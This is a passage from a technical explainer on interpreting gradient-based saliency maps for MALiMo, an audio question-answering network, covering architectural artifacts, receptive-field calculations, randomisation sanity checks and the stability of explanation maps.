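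The gradient for a map nearer the input passes back through more layers, some of which add patterns to the map. A strided convolution, for example, shrinks a grid by moving its filter several positions at a time, so input values at different positions can be multiplied by different numbers of filter weights, or by different weights.

*Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which the input is a 16-by-16 grid of ones. A two-by-two filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 moves across the grid two positions at a time, so each input value is multiplied by exactly one weight. In the gradient of the summed output, one value in each two-by-two block is −1 and the other three are 1, even though the input is uniform and no training has taken place. Taking the gradient's norm would remove this pattern, because 1 and −1 have the same magnitude, but weights of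 3 and 1 would leave a visible pattern.

*Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020) explains why this happens in general. The gradient calculation for a strided convolution is a transposed convolution, which enlarges a grid and is known for producing checkerboards. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) describes the extreme case, a 1×1 filter that moves two positions at a time, as in the image classifiers ResNet34 and ResNet50. The filter reads one value in four, so the other three receive no gradient through that layer.

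MALiMo's first layer has a pattern of this kind. Its filters are 12 frames wide and move 9 frames at a time, so three of every nine frames fall under two neighbouring filter positions and the other six fall under one. A gradient map drawn directly on the spectrogram may therefore show faint vertical stripes every 90 milliseconds, which someone looking for rapid events could mistake for a rhythm in the recording.

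Max pooling inside the network adds to the problem because it sends the gradient to one value in each block and zero to the rest. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured how much of a gradient's strength lies in fine, rapidly alternating detail. In ResNet50, this share rose sharply at each max-pooling layer. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, so the network's structure must account for much of the rise. Replacing max pooling with average pooling reduced the fine detail.

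Muzellec and colleagues treated these patterns as noise and smoothed them away with a filter that removes fine detail from the gradient. They scored a map by how quickly the network's confidence returned as the highest-ranked pixels were restored, minus how much confidence remained as those pixels were removed. For plain gradients on ResNet50, the filter raised this score from 0.18 to 0.28 on images not used to choose the filter. A second measure, the correlation between a map's values and the effect of removing random sets of pixels, barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.39. The best filter strength also differed between networks and between attribution methods, so there is no single setting to reuse on spectrograms. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) still cites pooling as the likely reason that gradient methods do poorly on convolutional networks, and includes the filter in its own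 comparison.

Herdt and colleagues changed the network instead. They replaced every strided convolution except the first with a smoother layer trained to imitate the original. ResNet50's accuracy fell only from 76.15% to 76.05%, and the maps became smoother. But for the attribution method DeepLIFT, the deletion score was 11.8% worse on average across the image classifiers' hidden layers. That score measures how much confidence remains as the highest-ranked pixels are removed. They suggest the score worsened because the original network's strides really do make it rely on some pixels more than others.

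If so, the checkerboard accurately shows the network's sensitivity, and smoothing it makes the map easier to read but less accurate. The checkerboard still carries no information about dogs or alarms, because the same grid would appear for any recording.

A map from MALiMo's last block avoids these patterns because the gradient doesn't reach the model's strided convolution or max-pooling layers, which all come before the modulated blocks.

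### Other families of network

Many current networks are transformers, which divide the input into patches and use attention to pass information between them. The layer that produces the answer matters as much in these networks. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight image classifiers. One of these, ViT-B/16, computes its answer from a single extra position called the class token, which doesn't correspond to any part of the image. The final layer's outputs for the image patches don't affect the score, so their gradient is exactly zero. A map made from them would be black, so Nishankar and colleagues had to use the gradient at the input to the last block instead.

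The differences between networks were large even where a map was possible. For plain gradients at the input, this was the share of each map that fell on the labelled object, where a random map would score 0.18:

| Network | Type | Share on the object |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 0.44 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer with a class token | 0.30 |
| Swin-B | Transformer with attention inside local windows | 0.29 |
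| MaxViT-S | Transformer with local and grid-wide attention | 0.28 |
| MobileViT-v2 | Mixture of convolution and transformer | 0.46 |

Nishankar and colleagues also ranked the methods on each network by how often the map's brightest pixel fell inside a box around the object. The average correlation between two networks' rankings was only 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. So an attribution method's success on one network is weak evidence that it will work on another.

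The networks differed in both type and size, from about 9 to 88 million parameters, and Nishankar and colleagues don't claim to separate the effects of the two. A low share on the object could also mean that a network uses the background more, and then the map would be right. Still, the results show that a map's appearance varies greatly with the network, even when the images and the formula are the same.

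In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) propose that what matters is how a network reads out its answer, not whether it is convolutional or a transformer. On pictures of semiconductor wafer defects, two convolutional networks and Swin, a transformer that keeps a spatial grid to the end, had deletion scores between 0.432 and 0.525 with Grad-CAM, where lower is better. A transformer with a class token scored 0.211 with a method that traces its attention weights. Swin's result fits their proposal because its score was closer to those of the convolutional networks than to that of the other transformer.

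That experiment is weaker evidence for the idea than it first appears, because the last network differed from the others in both its explanation method and its readout. The ordering also reversed when Jia and colleagues filled the removed regions with a blurred image instead of zeros. The chain rule is a stronger reason to look at the readout, because it doesn't depend on how the removed regions are filled.

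### Computing the map that the architecture alone would give

Before interpreting a map, a researcher can check for all of this by listing the operations between the mapped values and the score, including every ReLU. If the list contains only 1×1 convolutions and average pooling before the classifier, the map is flat. A non-flat map then means the software took the gradient at a different point in the network.

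For a longer list, simulation is easier than algebra. The simulation keeps the trained layers after the mapped layer, gives every cell in the mapped layer the same set of values, such as each feature map's average over the recording, and computes the map again. Any remaining variation between cells cannot come from the timing of the sounds, because the mapped layer no longer contains timing information. In MALiMo, the modulation scales and shifts should stay as they were for the original recording and question. With max pooling the cells would tie, so it is better to add a little random noise and average the maps over many runs.

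In this simulation, padding reduces the gradients at the edges of the map. Suppose a filter with three weights of 1 slides along a row of cells, with zeros added at both ends, and the network then averages the outputs. A cell in the middle of the row contributes to three outputs, but the first and last cells contribute to only two, so their gradients are a third smaller. On a spectrogram, this darkens the start and end of the clip, which contain the answers to "what was the first sound?" and "what was the last sound?"

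Measuring how much of a map is due to the switches requires the original recording, because constant values set each switch the same way almost everywhere. The ReLU between the mapped values and the pooling shows how many feature maps are on at each cell. If the square root of this count closely matches the gradient-norm map, the map mostly shows where the layer is active, and a loud stretch of the recording might produce it whatever the question. If the two differ, the feature maps' unequal weights are shaping the map, and repeating the comparison with another question about the same clip shows how much the question changes it. Gradient times activation should accompany both the count and the gradient-norm map, since it restores the strengths that the switches leave out.

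## How precisely a bright cell points to a moment in the recording

A bright patch laid over a spectrogram represents a cell in a late layer, and that cell's value can depend on much more sound than the patch covers. How precisely the patch locates a moment in the recording depends on the distance between neighbouring cells and on the receptive field, the stretch of input that can influence one cell. Readers can work out both from the filter widths and strides that a paper reports.

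### The size of a cell

MALiMo's first convolution moves nine frames at a time, and three pooling steps then each halve the grid along both axes. Neighbouring cells in a late layer are therefore 9 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 72 frames apart, or 0.72 seconds. Only the pooling steps shrink the frequency axis, so a cell covers 8 of the 64 mel bands. An average training clip of 80.8 seconds becomes a grid of about 112 by 8 cells, and the shortest clip becomes about 14 by 8.

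This assumes that the stride of nine is along the time axis. Fayek and Johnson write the stride as 1×9 without naming the axes, but only the time axis fits the rest of the design. The second controller averages blocks of eight by eight cells, so it needs at least eight rows. A stride of nine along frequency would reduce the 64 bands to about seven rows, and three halvings would then leave at most one. With the stride along time, the three halvings reduce the 64 bands to exactly eight rows.

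Neighbouring events in DAQA overlap by up to half a second, so the whole transition between two sounds can fall inside one cell. Some enlargement routines also align the centres of the outermost cells with the edges of the picture, which shifts the start and end of the map by another 0.36 seconds.

### The sound that can influence a cell

Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive a formula for the receptive field that works one layer at a time. Start with a field of one frame. Each layer then adds its filter width minus one, multiplied by the spacing of its inputs in frames. For MALiMo's time axis this gives:

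| Layer | Width | Spacing of inputs (frames) | Receptive field (frames) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| Next convolution | 3 | 9 | 30 |
| Pooling | 2 | 9 | 39 |
| Two convolutions | 3 each | 18 | 111 |
| Pooling | 2 | 18 | 129 |
| Two convolutions | 3 each | 36 | 273 |
| Pooling | 2 | 36 | 309 |
| 24 convolutions in the six MALiMo blocks | 3 each | 72 | 3,765 |

After the three early blocks, a cell depends on 309 frames, or 3.1 seconds. The six MALiMo blocks contain 24 convolutions of size 3×3, two in each FiLM layer, and each convolution adds 144 frames. After the last block, a cell therefore depends on 3,765 frames, about 38 seconds, or nearly half an average clip. The 1×1 convolution that follows adds no frames, so this span is the same whichever candidate layer the 2019 map came from.

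The same calculation for frequency gives a receptive field of 36 bands after the early blocks and 420 at the end, although the spectrogram has only 64. After six of the 24 convolutions, every cell's receptive field already reaches every band. The height of a bright patch is therefore a poor guide to the pitch of the sound that produced it.

A cell's receptive field extends about 19 seconds before and after it. If each event count from 5 to 12 is equally common across clips, an average event lasts nine or ten seconds, so the field can hold about four events. The field of a cell just before the alarm includes the alarm and probably the sound after it. In a clip shorter than 19 seconds, every cell can depend on the entire recording.

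Receptive fields this wide are normal. Araujo and colleagues calculate a field 1,027 pixels wide for the image classifier ResNet-101, and note that in recent networks the field usually covers the whole image.

### The effective receptive field

The calculation so far gives the theoretical receptive field, which contains everything that could influence a cell, however weakly. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) showed that most of the influence usually comes from a smaller region around the centre.

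The reason is the number of paths. Suppose every filter is three wide and all its weights are 1. After one layer, the three inputs have influences of 1, 1 and 1. After two layers, five inputs have influences of 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, and after three layers the pattern is 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1. The middle input can reach the output by seven routes and the outermost by only one. With more layers the pattern approaches a bell curve, whose standard deviation for n layers of width k is

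σ = √( n(k² − 1) / 12 )

The theoretical receptive field grows in proportion to the number of layers, n, but the width of the effective field, σ, grows only in proportion to √n, so the effective field covers a smaller share of the theoretical one as a network gets deeper.

For MALiMo's 24 convolutions, the formula gives a standard deviation of √(24 × 8 / 12) = 4 cells, or 2.9 seconds, and the early layers add very little. The size of the effective field depends on where one draws its edge. Luo and colleagues take one standard deviation as the radius in their theory. Koutini, Eghbal-zadeh and Widmer (2021), in *Receptive Field Regularization Techniques for Audio Classification and Tagging*, use a total width of four standard deviations, which would be about 12 seconds here. *Scalable data-driven modeling of microstructure evolution by learning local dependency* (2025) counts every input point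 whose gradient exceeds 1% of the largest, which would give about 18 seconds on a bell curve.

These are rough figures for an idealised network with equal weights, no ReLUs and no skip connections. MALiMo has skip connections, which according to Luo and colleagues make the effective field smaller. Training tends to make it larger. In one of their networks, which labels every part of a street scene, the theoretical field was 505 pixels wide, and the effective field grew from about 100 pixels before training to about 150 after it.

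Shrinking the grid also widens the effective field. *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) measured the effective field in ResNet-50 on 5,000 photographs and found that it grew from one stage to the next by roughly the same factor as the stride. This matters for a network like MALiMo, where neighboring cells are already 72 frames apart.

My best guess from all this would be an effective field of several seconds to perhaps twenty.

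 Fayek and Johnson don't report a measurement, but anyone with the trained network can make one.

### Measuring it for one cell

The procedure of Luo and colleagues sets the gradient to 1 at one unit and to 0 everywhere else, then backpropagates to the input. Adapted to a bright cell in MALiMo, it has four steps:

1. Run the network in evaluation mode on the recording and question, and pick the bright cell. Most studies use the central position, as *Unveiling the Spatial-temporal Effective Receptive Fields of Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) points out, but the calculation works at any position.
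2. Keep the answer score's gradients at that cell, set those at all other cells to zero, and backpropagate to the spectrogram. Using these gradients instead of a 1 gives each feature map a weight that matches its effect on the answer.
3. Take absolute values and add them up over the 64 bands, which leaves one curve over time.
4. Calculate the curve's centre and standard deviation, and draw the curve under the saliency map.

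The result depends on the recording, because different sounds switch different ReLUs on. Koutini and colleagues therefore average the gradients over a whole test set. A claim about a single figure depends on the curve for that recording, and comparing it with the average shows whether it is typical.

A percentage may be more useful than a width. *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* (2026) reports the share of a model's sensitivity that lies within a fixed distance of the point in question. For a temporal question, the natural equivalent is the share within the event under the bright cell. If 90% of the curve falls on the sound before the alarm, the cell can fairly be associated with that sound, but at 40% it depends at least as much on the surrounding audio.

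### Influence from outside the receptive field

A receptive field calculated from the convolutions alone leaves out MALiMo's second controller, through which a sound in the first ten seconds can change a cell a minute later. Each controller step covers eight columns of cells, or 5.8 seconds, so an average clip has 14 steps and the shortest has only one.

Accuracy figures in Fayek and Johnson suggest that the route matters. A two-block MALiMo and a four-layer FiLM have the same convolutional field, 14.6 seconds by the formula above. On query questions, MALiMo scores 78.21% and FiLM 56.69%. Doubling FiLM's question controller raises its score to only 61.04%. But at the smallest size, a one-block MALiMo scores 46.73%, below a two-layer FiLM's 56.23%.

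The measurement from the previous section can separate the two routes if it is run twice, once as described and once with the controller's scales and shifts held constant during backpropagation. The difference between the two curves is due to the controller. The convolutions contribute nothing beyond 19 seconds from the cell, so any gradient there must have come through the controller.

A route like this is easy to underestimate. Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, studied normalisation layers that rescale each value using an average over the whole input sequence. In one such layer, any single distant position had about 0.00003 of the direct path's influence, but all the distant positions together had as much influence as the direct path. On synthetic sequences where the correct label rarely changed, a network whose convolutions reached only 9 of 4,096 positions had an accuracy of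 0.967. This was well above Tian's bound of 0.548 for 9 positions and close to 0.976, the best possible accuracy using the entire sequence.

In evaluation mode, MALiMo's batch normalisation uses stored averages, so it doesn't create such a path. Other audio networks do have one. *Diffusion Buffer for Online Generative Speech Enhancement* (2025) notes that either self-attention or group normalisation makes the receptive field of its speech-enhancement network at least as long as the input. For those networks, the layer-by-layer sum gives only the reach of the convolutions.

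MALiMo adds two grids of relative positions, called coordinate channels, so a cell's values can encode when a sound occurred as well as what it was. Suppose one feature map responds to alarms, and another holds the same response multiplied by the time coordinate. Dividing the average of the second by the average of the first gives the alarm's position in the clip. If the network has a similar pair for fire engines, the classifier can compare the two positions after pooling. This comparison would happen after the mapped layer, so the saliency map would show only which cells supplied the times.

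Tian cites earlier work showing that convolutional networks also get information about position from the zeros that pad the input, most strongly near the edges of the clip. Removing the coordinate channels would therefore not remove all of this information.

### How much one location can hold

An experiment on images suggests that a single cell can contain information about more than the object underneath it. Perez and colleagues trained a version of FiLM on CLEVR with only 1×1 convolutions and no coordinate channels. Once the image features entered this network, no information could pass between locations before the global pooling. Many CLEVR questions depend on spatial relations, such as which object is to the left of another, but the network still reached 95.3% accuracy, compared with 97.4% for the best design.

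Perez and colleagues conclude that a single location in the image features held enough spatial information for reasoning. This is plausible because the features came from a late stage of a pretrained ResNet-101, where the receptive field is far wider than the 224-pixel images. A cell over a red cube could therefore also carry information about the blue sphere beside it.

The experiment shows that the modulated layers didn't need to compare locations. It doesn't show that one location was enough for each answer, because after pooling, the classifier could still combine information from different locations. In such a network, the map would look the same whether a bright cell over the cube reflected the cube, the sphere or the relation between them.

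Fayek and Johnson report no equivalent test for sound. Such a test would replace MALiMo's 24 later convolutions with 1×1 filters and remove both the coordinate channels and the second controller, so that each cell would draw on 3.1 seconds of sound. If accuracy on "before" and "after" questions then fell sharply, the network would need one of the removed parts to relate events more than 3.1 seconds apart.

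### Reading a time from the map

For the fire-truck question, the 2019 map supports the claim that the answer score is sensitive to late-layer values at cells centred on the segment just before the alarm. Claiming that the score is sensitive to the *sound* in that segment also requires the measured curve for those cells, because their values could depend partly on the alarm, on the sound after it or, through the controller, on anything in the clip.

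A bright patch in an unexpected place is also weak evidence that the network ignored the right event. If the brightest cell lay on the alarm, the network might still have used the sound before it, since that sound is well inside the cell's receptive field.

Taking the gradient at the input spectrogram avoids the receptive-field problem, because each value belongs to a known frame and band. For an average clip, such a map has about 517,000 values instead of 900. *SEMamba++* (2026), which presents a system for restoring damaged speech, makes maps at this level by multiplying the positive input gradients by the spectrogram. But those maps explain outputs of the system's first layer, so the gradient passes through little of the network.

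In MALiMo, the gradient passes back through 30 convolutions wider than one cell, their ReLUs and three max-pooling steps, and it is noisy by the time it reaches the input. Luo and colleagues averaged over at least 20 runs to get smooth curves, whereas a saliency map usually comes from a single recording. Averaging the map over windows of about 0.7 seconds removes some of the noise but loses the finer resolution. Each value still refers to the sound in its own window.

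An input map includes the controller's influence, but that influence is hard to see because it is spread over the whole clip. It may be too faint to show up on a colour scale set by a few sharp peaks. Summing the gradient's magnitude over long stretches of the recording, as well as looking at the peaks, would reveal it.

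## Checking that the map depends on training and is stable

A saliency map can point to a precise moment and still reflect little of what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some maps look strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in a picture without any network, training or question. The start of an alarm is a sharp edge on a spectrogram, so a map could highlight it simply because it is an edge.

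Randomisation tests replace a network's trained weights with random ones and measure how much the map changes. If the map barely changes, its pattern comes from the recording and the architecture. Stability tests make a change that should hardly matter, such as adding faint noise to the recording, and check whether the map stays roughly the same.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues' first test replaces trained weights with random ones. The cascading version re-initialises the layers one after another, starting from the output layer, and redraws the map after each step until all the weights are random. Another version re-initialises one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in the others. Adebayo and colleagues ran the cascade in 17 stages on Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, and also tested smaller networks trained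 on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

The second test trains a new network on the training set with its labels shuffled, so the network can only memorise them. Adebayo and colleagues trained such networks until they got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right, although the networks did no better than guessing on new images. If a map looks the same for a network trained this way as for one trained on the true labels, the map cannot depend on the relation between images and labels.

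They compared maps mainly by rank correlation and structural similarity (SSIM). Rank correlation ranks the points of each map by brightness and compares the two orders, giving 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. SSIM compares the maps window by window. As a baseline for unrelated maps, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and both measures averaged about 0.0003.

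| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into pieces |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Outline of the object stays visible, but the signs change | Same |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Map changes, but still covers most of the digit |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass their tests, while guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, fails, as does its combination with Grad-CAM. In one example, guided backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps for a network trained to estimate children's ages from skeletal X-rays and for the same network with random weights.

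This mildly favors the 2019 figure, since its gradient norm is closest to the plain gradient. But the tests used gradients at the pixels of photographs, and results can differ between networks. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested four methods on three networks that find and name objects. They scored by eye how strongly each map responded to random weights. All four methods scored 7 on one network and 5 on another. On the third, two scored 5 and the other two scored 1. Anyone who publishes a map therefore needs to run the test on their own network.

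### Problems with the similarity scores

A high similarity doesn't always mean that a map ignores training. *A Note About* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) replied to an early version of the work, which had reported rank correlations near 1 for integrated gradients on handwritten digits. Nearly 80% of a typical digit image is black, and integrated gradients with a black baseline gives every black pixel exactly 0, whatever the network. Any two such maps of one image therefore agree on most pixels. Even two vectors of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if the same half of the positions in each is set to zero.

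With the black pixels left out, the correlation fell sharply but levelled off at about 0.4. The remaining correlation comes from the image, because integrated gradients multiplies by the pixel values. When Sundararajan and Taly multiplied one image by two sets of random numbers, the results had an average correlation of 0.424. The original analysis had also taken absolute values. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0.

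Both problems can arise with sound. Silence that pads clips to a common length can give two maps a long stretch of near-identical values, so that stretch is best left out of the comparison. A gradient norm also has no sign. Computing gradient times activation alongside it restores the sign, but also the multiplier. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, found that removing the multiplier from integrated gradients roughly halved the structural similarity between maps from trained and randomised networks on photographs. On text, the maps became dissimilar after randomisation with or without the multiplier. They recommend comparing maps with and without it.

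A low similarity can mislead as well. In each window, the main part of SSIM for maps A and B is

[(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

where μ is a map's average in the window, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two maps, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Random noise has a covariance of about zero with everything, which makes the second factor tiny. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that a map of pure noise therefore gets nearly the best possible score. Gradients in ReLU networks behave much like noise, so part of their success in the test may come from the noise.

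### When a correct map should stay the same

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object to the choice of task. If an image contains only a digit, the correct map highlights the digit, but so will the map from an untrained network that responds to any pen stroke. The two maps then match even if the saliency method works perfectly.

They therefore built tasks in which only part of the image matters. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to images of digits. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the addition, both with 99% accuracy. For the same image, the two networks' maps highlighted different objects, and neither resembled the map from an untrained network. This held for both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient. Yona and Greenfeld show example images rather than similarity scores, but these are enough to show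 that a method can fail on one task and pass on another. They conclude that the test may be too weak to separate methods.

DAQA is fairly well suited to checking whether the map depends on training, because each clip contains several events and there is no reason for an untrained network to respond more strongly to the one the question is about.

Binder and colleagues object that the cascade, which randomises from the top, leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to some part of the input, no later layer can respond to it either, so a correct map stays dark there. Strong activations also tend to stay influential when the weights are random. They prove that if two equally large groups of activations differ in strength by at least a factor of ten, the chance that the weaker group contributes more to a randomised neuron is about 3% at most. Skip connections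 preserve even more, because they carry values past the randomised layer. In ResNet-34, re-initialising one late layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones.

They also found that the test's results conflict with those of a more direct check. When they blurred the highlighted regions of 1,000 photographs and measured the fall in the network's confidence, guided backpropagation, which fails the randomisation test, did better than the plain gradient. They advise using the test only to establish whether randomisation has any effect on a map, not to rank the methods that pass. That seems right to me, and it makes the test more useful for rejecting a figure than for recommending one.

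### Where the tests stand in 2026

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two fixes for the weight-randomization test. The first averages each map over noisy copies of the input before comparing maps, which reduces the influence of noise. The second replaces the similarity score with a measure of how much more complex the map becomes once all the weights are random.

Researchers still use the original idea, usually alongside other checks. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists weight randomisation among its measures of fidelity. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the objections of Binder and colleagues and runs the test as a "complementary diagnostic tool". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which includes a reporting checklist, calls the two randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient.

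Versions of the randomisation test differ so much that their numbers are hard to compare. *Hidden Monotonicity* re-initialises the last three feed-forward layers, while *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) re-initialises ten randomly chosen layers and adds a second test that shuffles the input's pixels. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) randomises the whole network. On 100 photographs, its maps for trained and random networks had an average correlation of 0.278, but the regions they highlighted shared only 4% of their combined area. Someone who saw only the correlation would probably expect more overlap.

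Kasmi and colleagues' wavelet method covers sound, but they ran the cascading randomization test only on photographs. The integrated gradients version of their method changed less than the SmoothGrad version. They attribute this to the fact that even random networks tend to favour low frequencies, which shows up as greater weight on coarse patterns.

### Running the cascade on MALiMo

For MALiMo, the cascade would begin with the classifier and continue through the 1×1 convolution and the six blocks to the early layers. The first step may change a gradient-norm map very little. On the most natural reading of the 2019 figure, each feature map k has a gradient cₖ wherever it is on and 0 wherever it is off. The map's value at a cell is then

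M(i,j) = √( sum of cₖ² over the feature maps that are on at that cell )

Replacing the trained classifier weights with untrained ones changes the numbers cₖ but not which feature maps are on. Suppose 90 of the 128 feature maps are on at one cell and 20 at another. If the cₖ have roughly similar sizes, the first cell is about √(90/20) ≈ 2.1 times as bright as the second with either set of weights.

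Binder and colleagues' objection applies here, since we would expect even a correct map to stay similar. The result would still be useful, because it would mean that the bright regions hardly depend on how the network turns its features into an answer.

Some details of the procedure affect the result:

- *Batch normalisation.* Its stored averages no longer fit once the weights below it are random. Recomputing them on some training clips avoids a network whose feature maps are nearly all on or all off.
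- *Repetition.* One random initialisation may be unusual. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used ten for each stage.
- *Resolution.* The comparison should use the original grid, not the enlarged map.
- *Chance level.* Neighbouring cells have similar values, so two unrelated maps can correlate by accident far more than a map and random noise do. Maps of other clips of the same length give a more realistic baseline than noise.

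The label test should shuffle answers within each question template, so that counting questions still have numbers as answers and each answer is as common as before. The results should also include training accuracy, because a network that has failed to memorise the shuffled answers has learned very little, and comparing its map with the original is much like using an untrained network.

### Three controls for a question about sound

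The full cascade is slow and damages the network as it runs. Three simpler comparisons address the most likely misreadings of a map like the one for the fire-truck question.

| Control | What to compute | What a close match suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | The map for the same clip and question, with random weights | The recording and the architecture produce the pattern without training |
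| Another question | The map for the same clip and trained network, with a different question | The question has little effect on where the map is bright |
| Loudness | The average energy in each cell, with no network | The map mostly shows where there is sound |

An untrained network can produce a saliency map that looks sensible. Adebayo and colleagues explain why using a network with a single 3×3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at each pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active outputs. In a uniform region, nearby outputs are either all active or all inactive, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, some are active and others aren't, so the gradient changes and the map traces the edge even if the filter is random. In an input-level map of a spectrogram, the same effect could mark the start of the alarm, which is right next to the segment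 that a question about "just before the alarm" refers to.

The question swap is the most informative control for a temporal question, because it keeps the properly trained network. It resembles Yona and Greenfeld's comparison of two networks trained on the same images, except that here one network does both tasks. The best swap changes a single word, such as "before" to "after", which moves the relevant segment to the other side of the alarm. Johnson and colleagues ran a similar test on images by exchanging "left" and "right" modules. Both maps should use the same score, such as "yes" minus "no", because otherwise the difference between them could come from the score instead of the question.

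The four questions in the 2019 figure are an informal version of this control, but they differ in several words, and the figure doesn't quantify how much the maps differ. The effect of replacing "before" with "after" also needs to be compared with the effect of rewording a question without changing its meaning. If rewording changes the map as much, the effect of replacing "before" with "after" is weak evidence of temporal reasoning.

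For the loudness control, the log-mel energies can be averaged over the 72 frames and 8 bands of each cell. A second version, blurred over several seconds, allows for the wide receptive field of a late layer. Partial correlation then shows how much of the similarity between two maps remains once loudness is taken into account:

r(A,B | L) = [r(A,B) − r(A,L) · r(B,L)] / √( [1 − r(A,L)²] · [1 − r(B,L)²] )

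Suppose the maps for the "before" and "after" questions correlate at 0.70 with each other, and each correlates at 0.80 with the loudness map. Controlling for loudness, their partial correlation is (0.70 − 0.64) / 0.36 ≈ 0.17, so loudness accounts for most of their correlation.

A saliency map that resembles the loudness map is expected when the question is "what was the loudest sound?" But it shows little about how the network answered "what came just before the alarm?", because the same bright regions would appear if the network had only detected that there was a sound.

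### Why a map can move when the answer doesn't

A gradient map depends on the slope of the score, which can change greatly even when the score that determines the answer barely changes. For example, the score s = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its slope, 1 + 10 cos(1000x), ranges from −9 to 11. Changing x by about 0.003 can move the slope from one extreme to the other.

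In real networks, the slope changes abruptly at the ReLUs. If a ReLU's input rises from −0.01 to 0.01, its output rises by only 0.01, but its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Faint noise can switch many ReLUs on or off in this way, and the resulting changes in the score may be small or cancel out.

According to Kokhlikyan and colleagues, Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) showed that nearly imperceptible changes to an image can manipulate its explanation, and that replacing ReLUs with Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, makes explanations more robust. With a moderately sharp Softplus, ln(1 + e^(10x))/10, the slope in the example above would rise only from about 0.48 to 0.52. However, the smoothed network differs slightly from the one that gave the answer, which is a drawback for anyone checking a published figure.

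Adebayo and colleagues cite two further demonstrations that saliency maps can be manipulated, one by Ghorbani and colleagues and one by Kindermans and colleagues. The second concerns changes to the input that the network cancels out exactly. Suppose a score is 3x, with x = 2. If we add 10 to every input and subtract 30 from the score, the network behaves identically. The gradient is still 3, so its norm is unaffected, but gradient times input rises from 6 to 36. The zero point of log energies depends on the reference level, so two laboratories using different levels could get different gradient-times-input maps from the same recording and equivalent networks.

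### Displaced maps in three audio networks

In *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026) tested whether small changes to a recording could shift its saliency map without changing the network's prediction. They used 100 recordings from SONICS, a dataset for detecting machine-made songs, and three networks that classify songs as real or fake. They made the maps with Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network and divides it among each layer's inputs.

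They measured displacement with the cosine similarity C between the original and altered maps, and with the overlap T of their top-ranked points. Their fragility score for a recording is

(1 − (C + T)/2) × Q

if the prediction stays the same, and 0 if it changes. Q is a measure of audio quality between 0 and 1. With C = 0.4, T = 0.2 and Q = 0.9, for example, the score is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63.

When the changes were chosen with human hearing in mind, the measured quality of the altered recordings stayed high. The median score on a standard 1-to-5 scale was between 4.15 and 4.89, depending on the network. These scores are computed estimates, not listeners' judgements.

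Kitłowski and colleagues then ranked the nine combinations of three networks and three ways of choosing the changes. A higher average rank means the maps were harder to displace.

| Network | Type | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| SpecTTTra | Attention-based, designed for long-range patterns in songs | 7.83 |
| VGGish | Convolutional | 4.17 |
| AST | Transformer on patches of the spectrogram | 3.00 |

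The most and least resistant networks both rely on attention, so the type of network doesn't predict resistance. A network can rank as resistant either because its map barely moves or because moving the map degrades the audio more. Dense, broadband music was easier to manipulate than sparse music with frequent silences. DAQA clips have back-to-back events and often background noise, so they may be closer to the dense music, but I don't know of any test of this.

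The experiment used a deliberate search for harmful changes, and no one suspects that the 2019 figure was made that way. But the finding that the same prediction can come with different maps still applies to that figure. Random changes are a better test of how much a map varies in ordinary use than the worst changes a search can find.

### Ordinary instability

The easiest check is to make about twenty copies of the recording, each with different faint random noise, confirm that the answer stays the same, and compare the maps. Their correlations with the original map give a baseline for judging the other controls. For example, if maps from the noisy copies correlate at 0.95 with the original and the map for a different question correlates at 0.94, changing the question has no visible effect, whereas a correlation of 0.40 would show an effect well beyond that of the noise.

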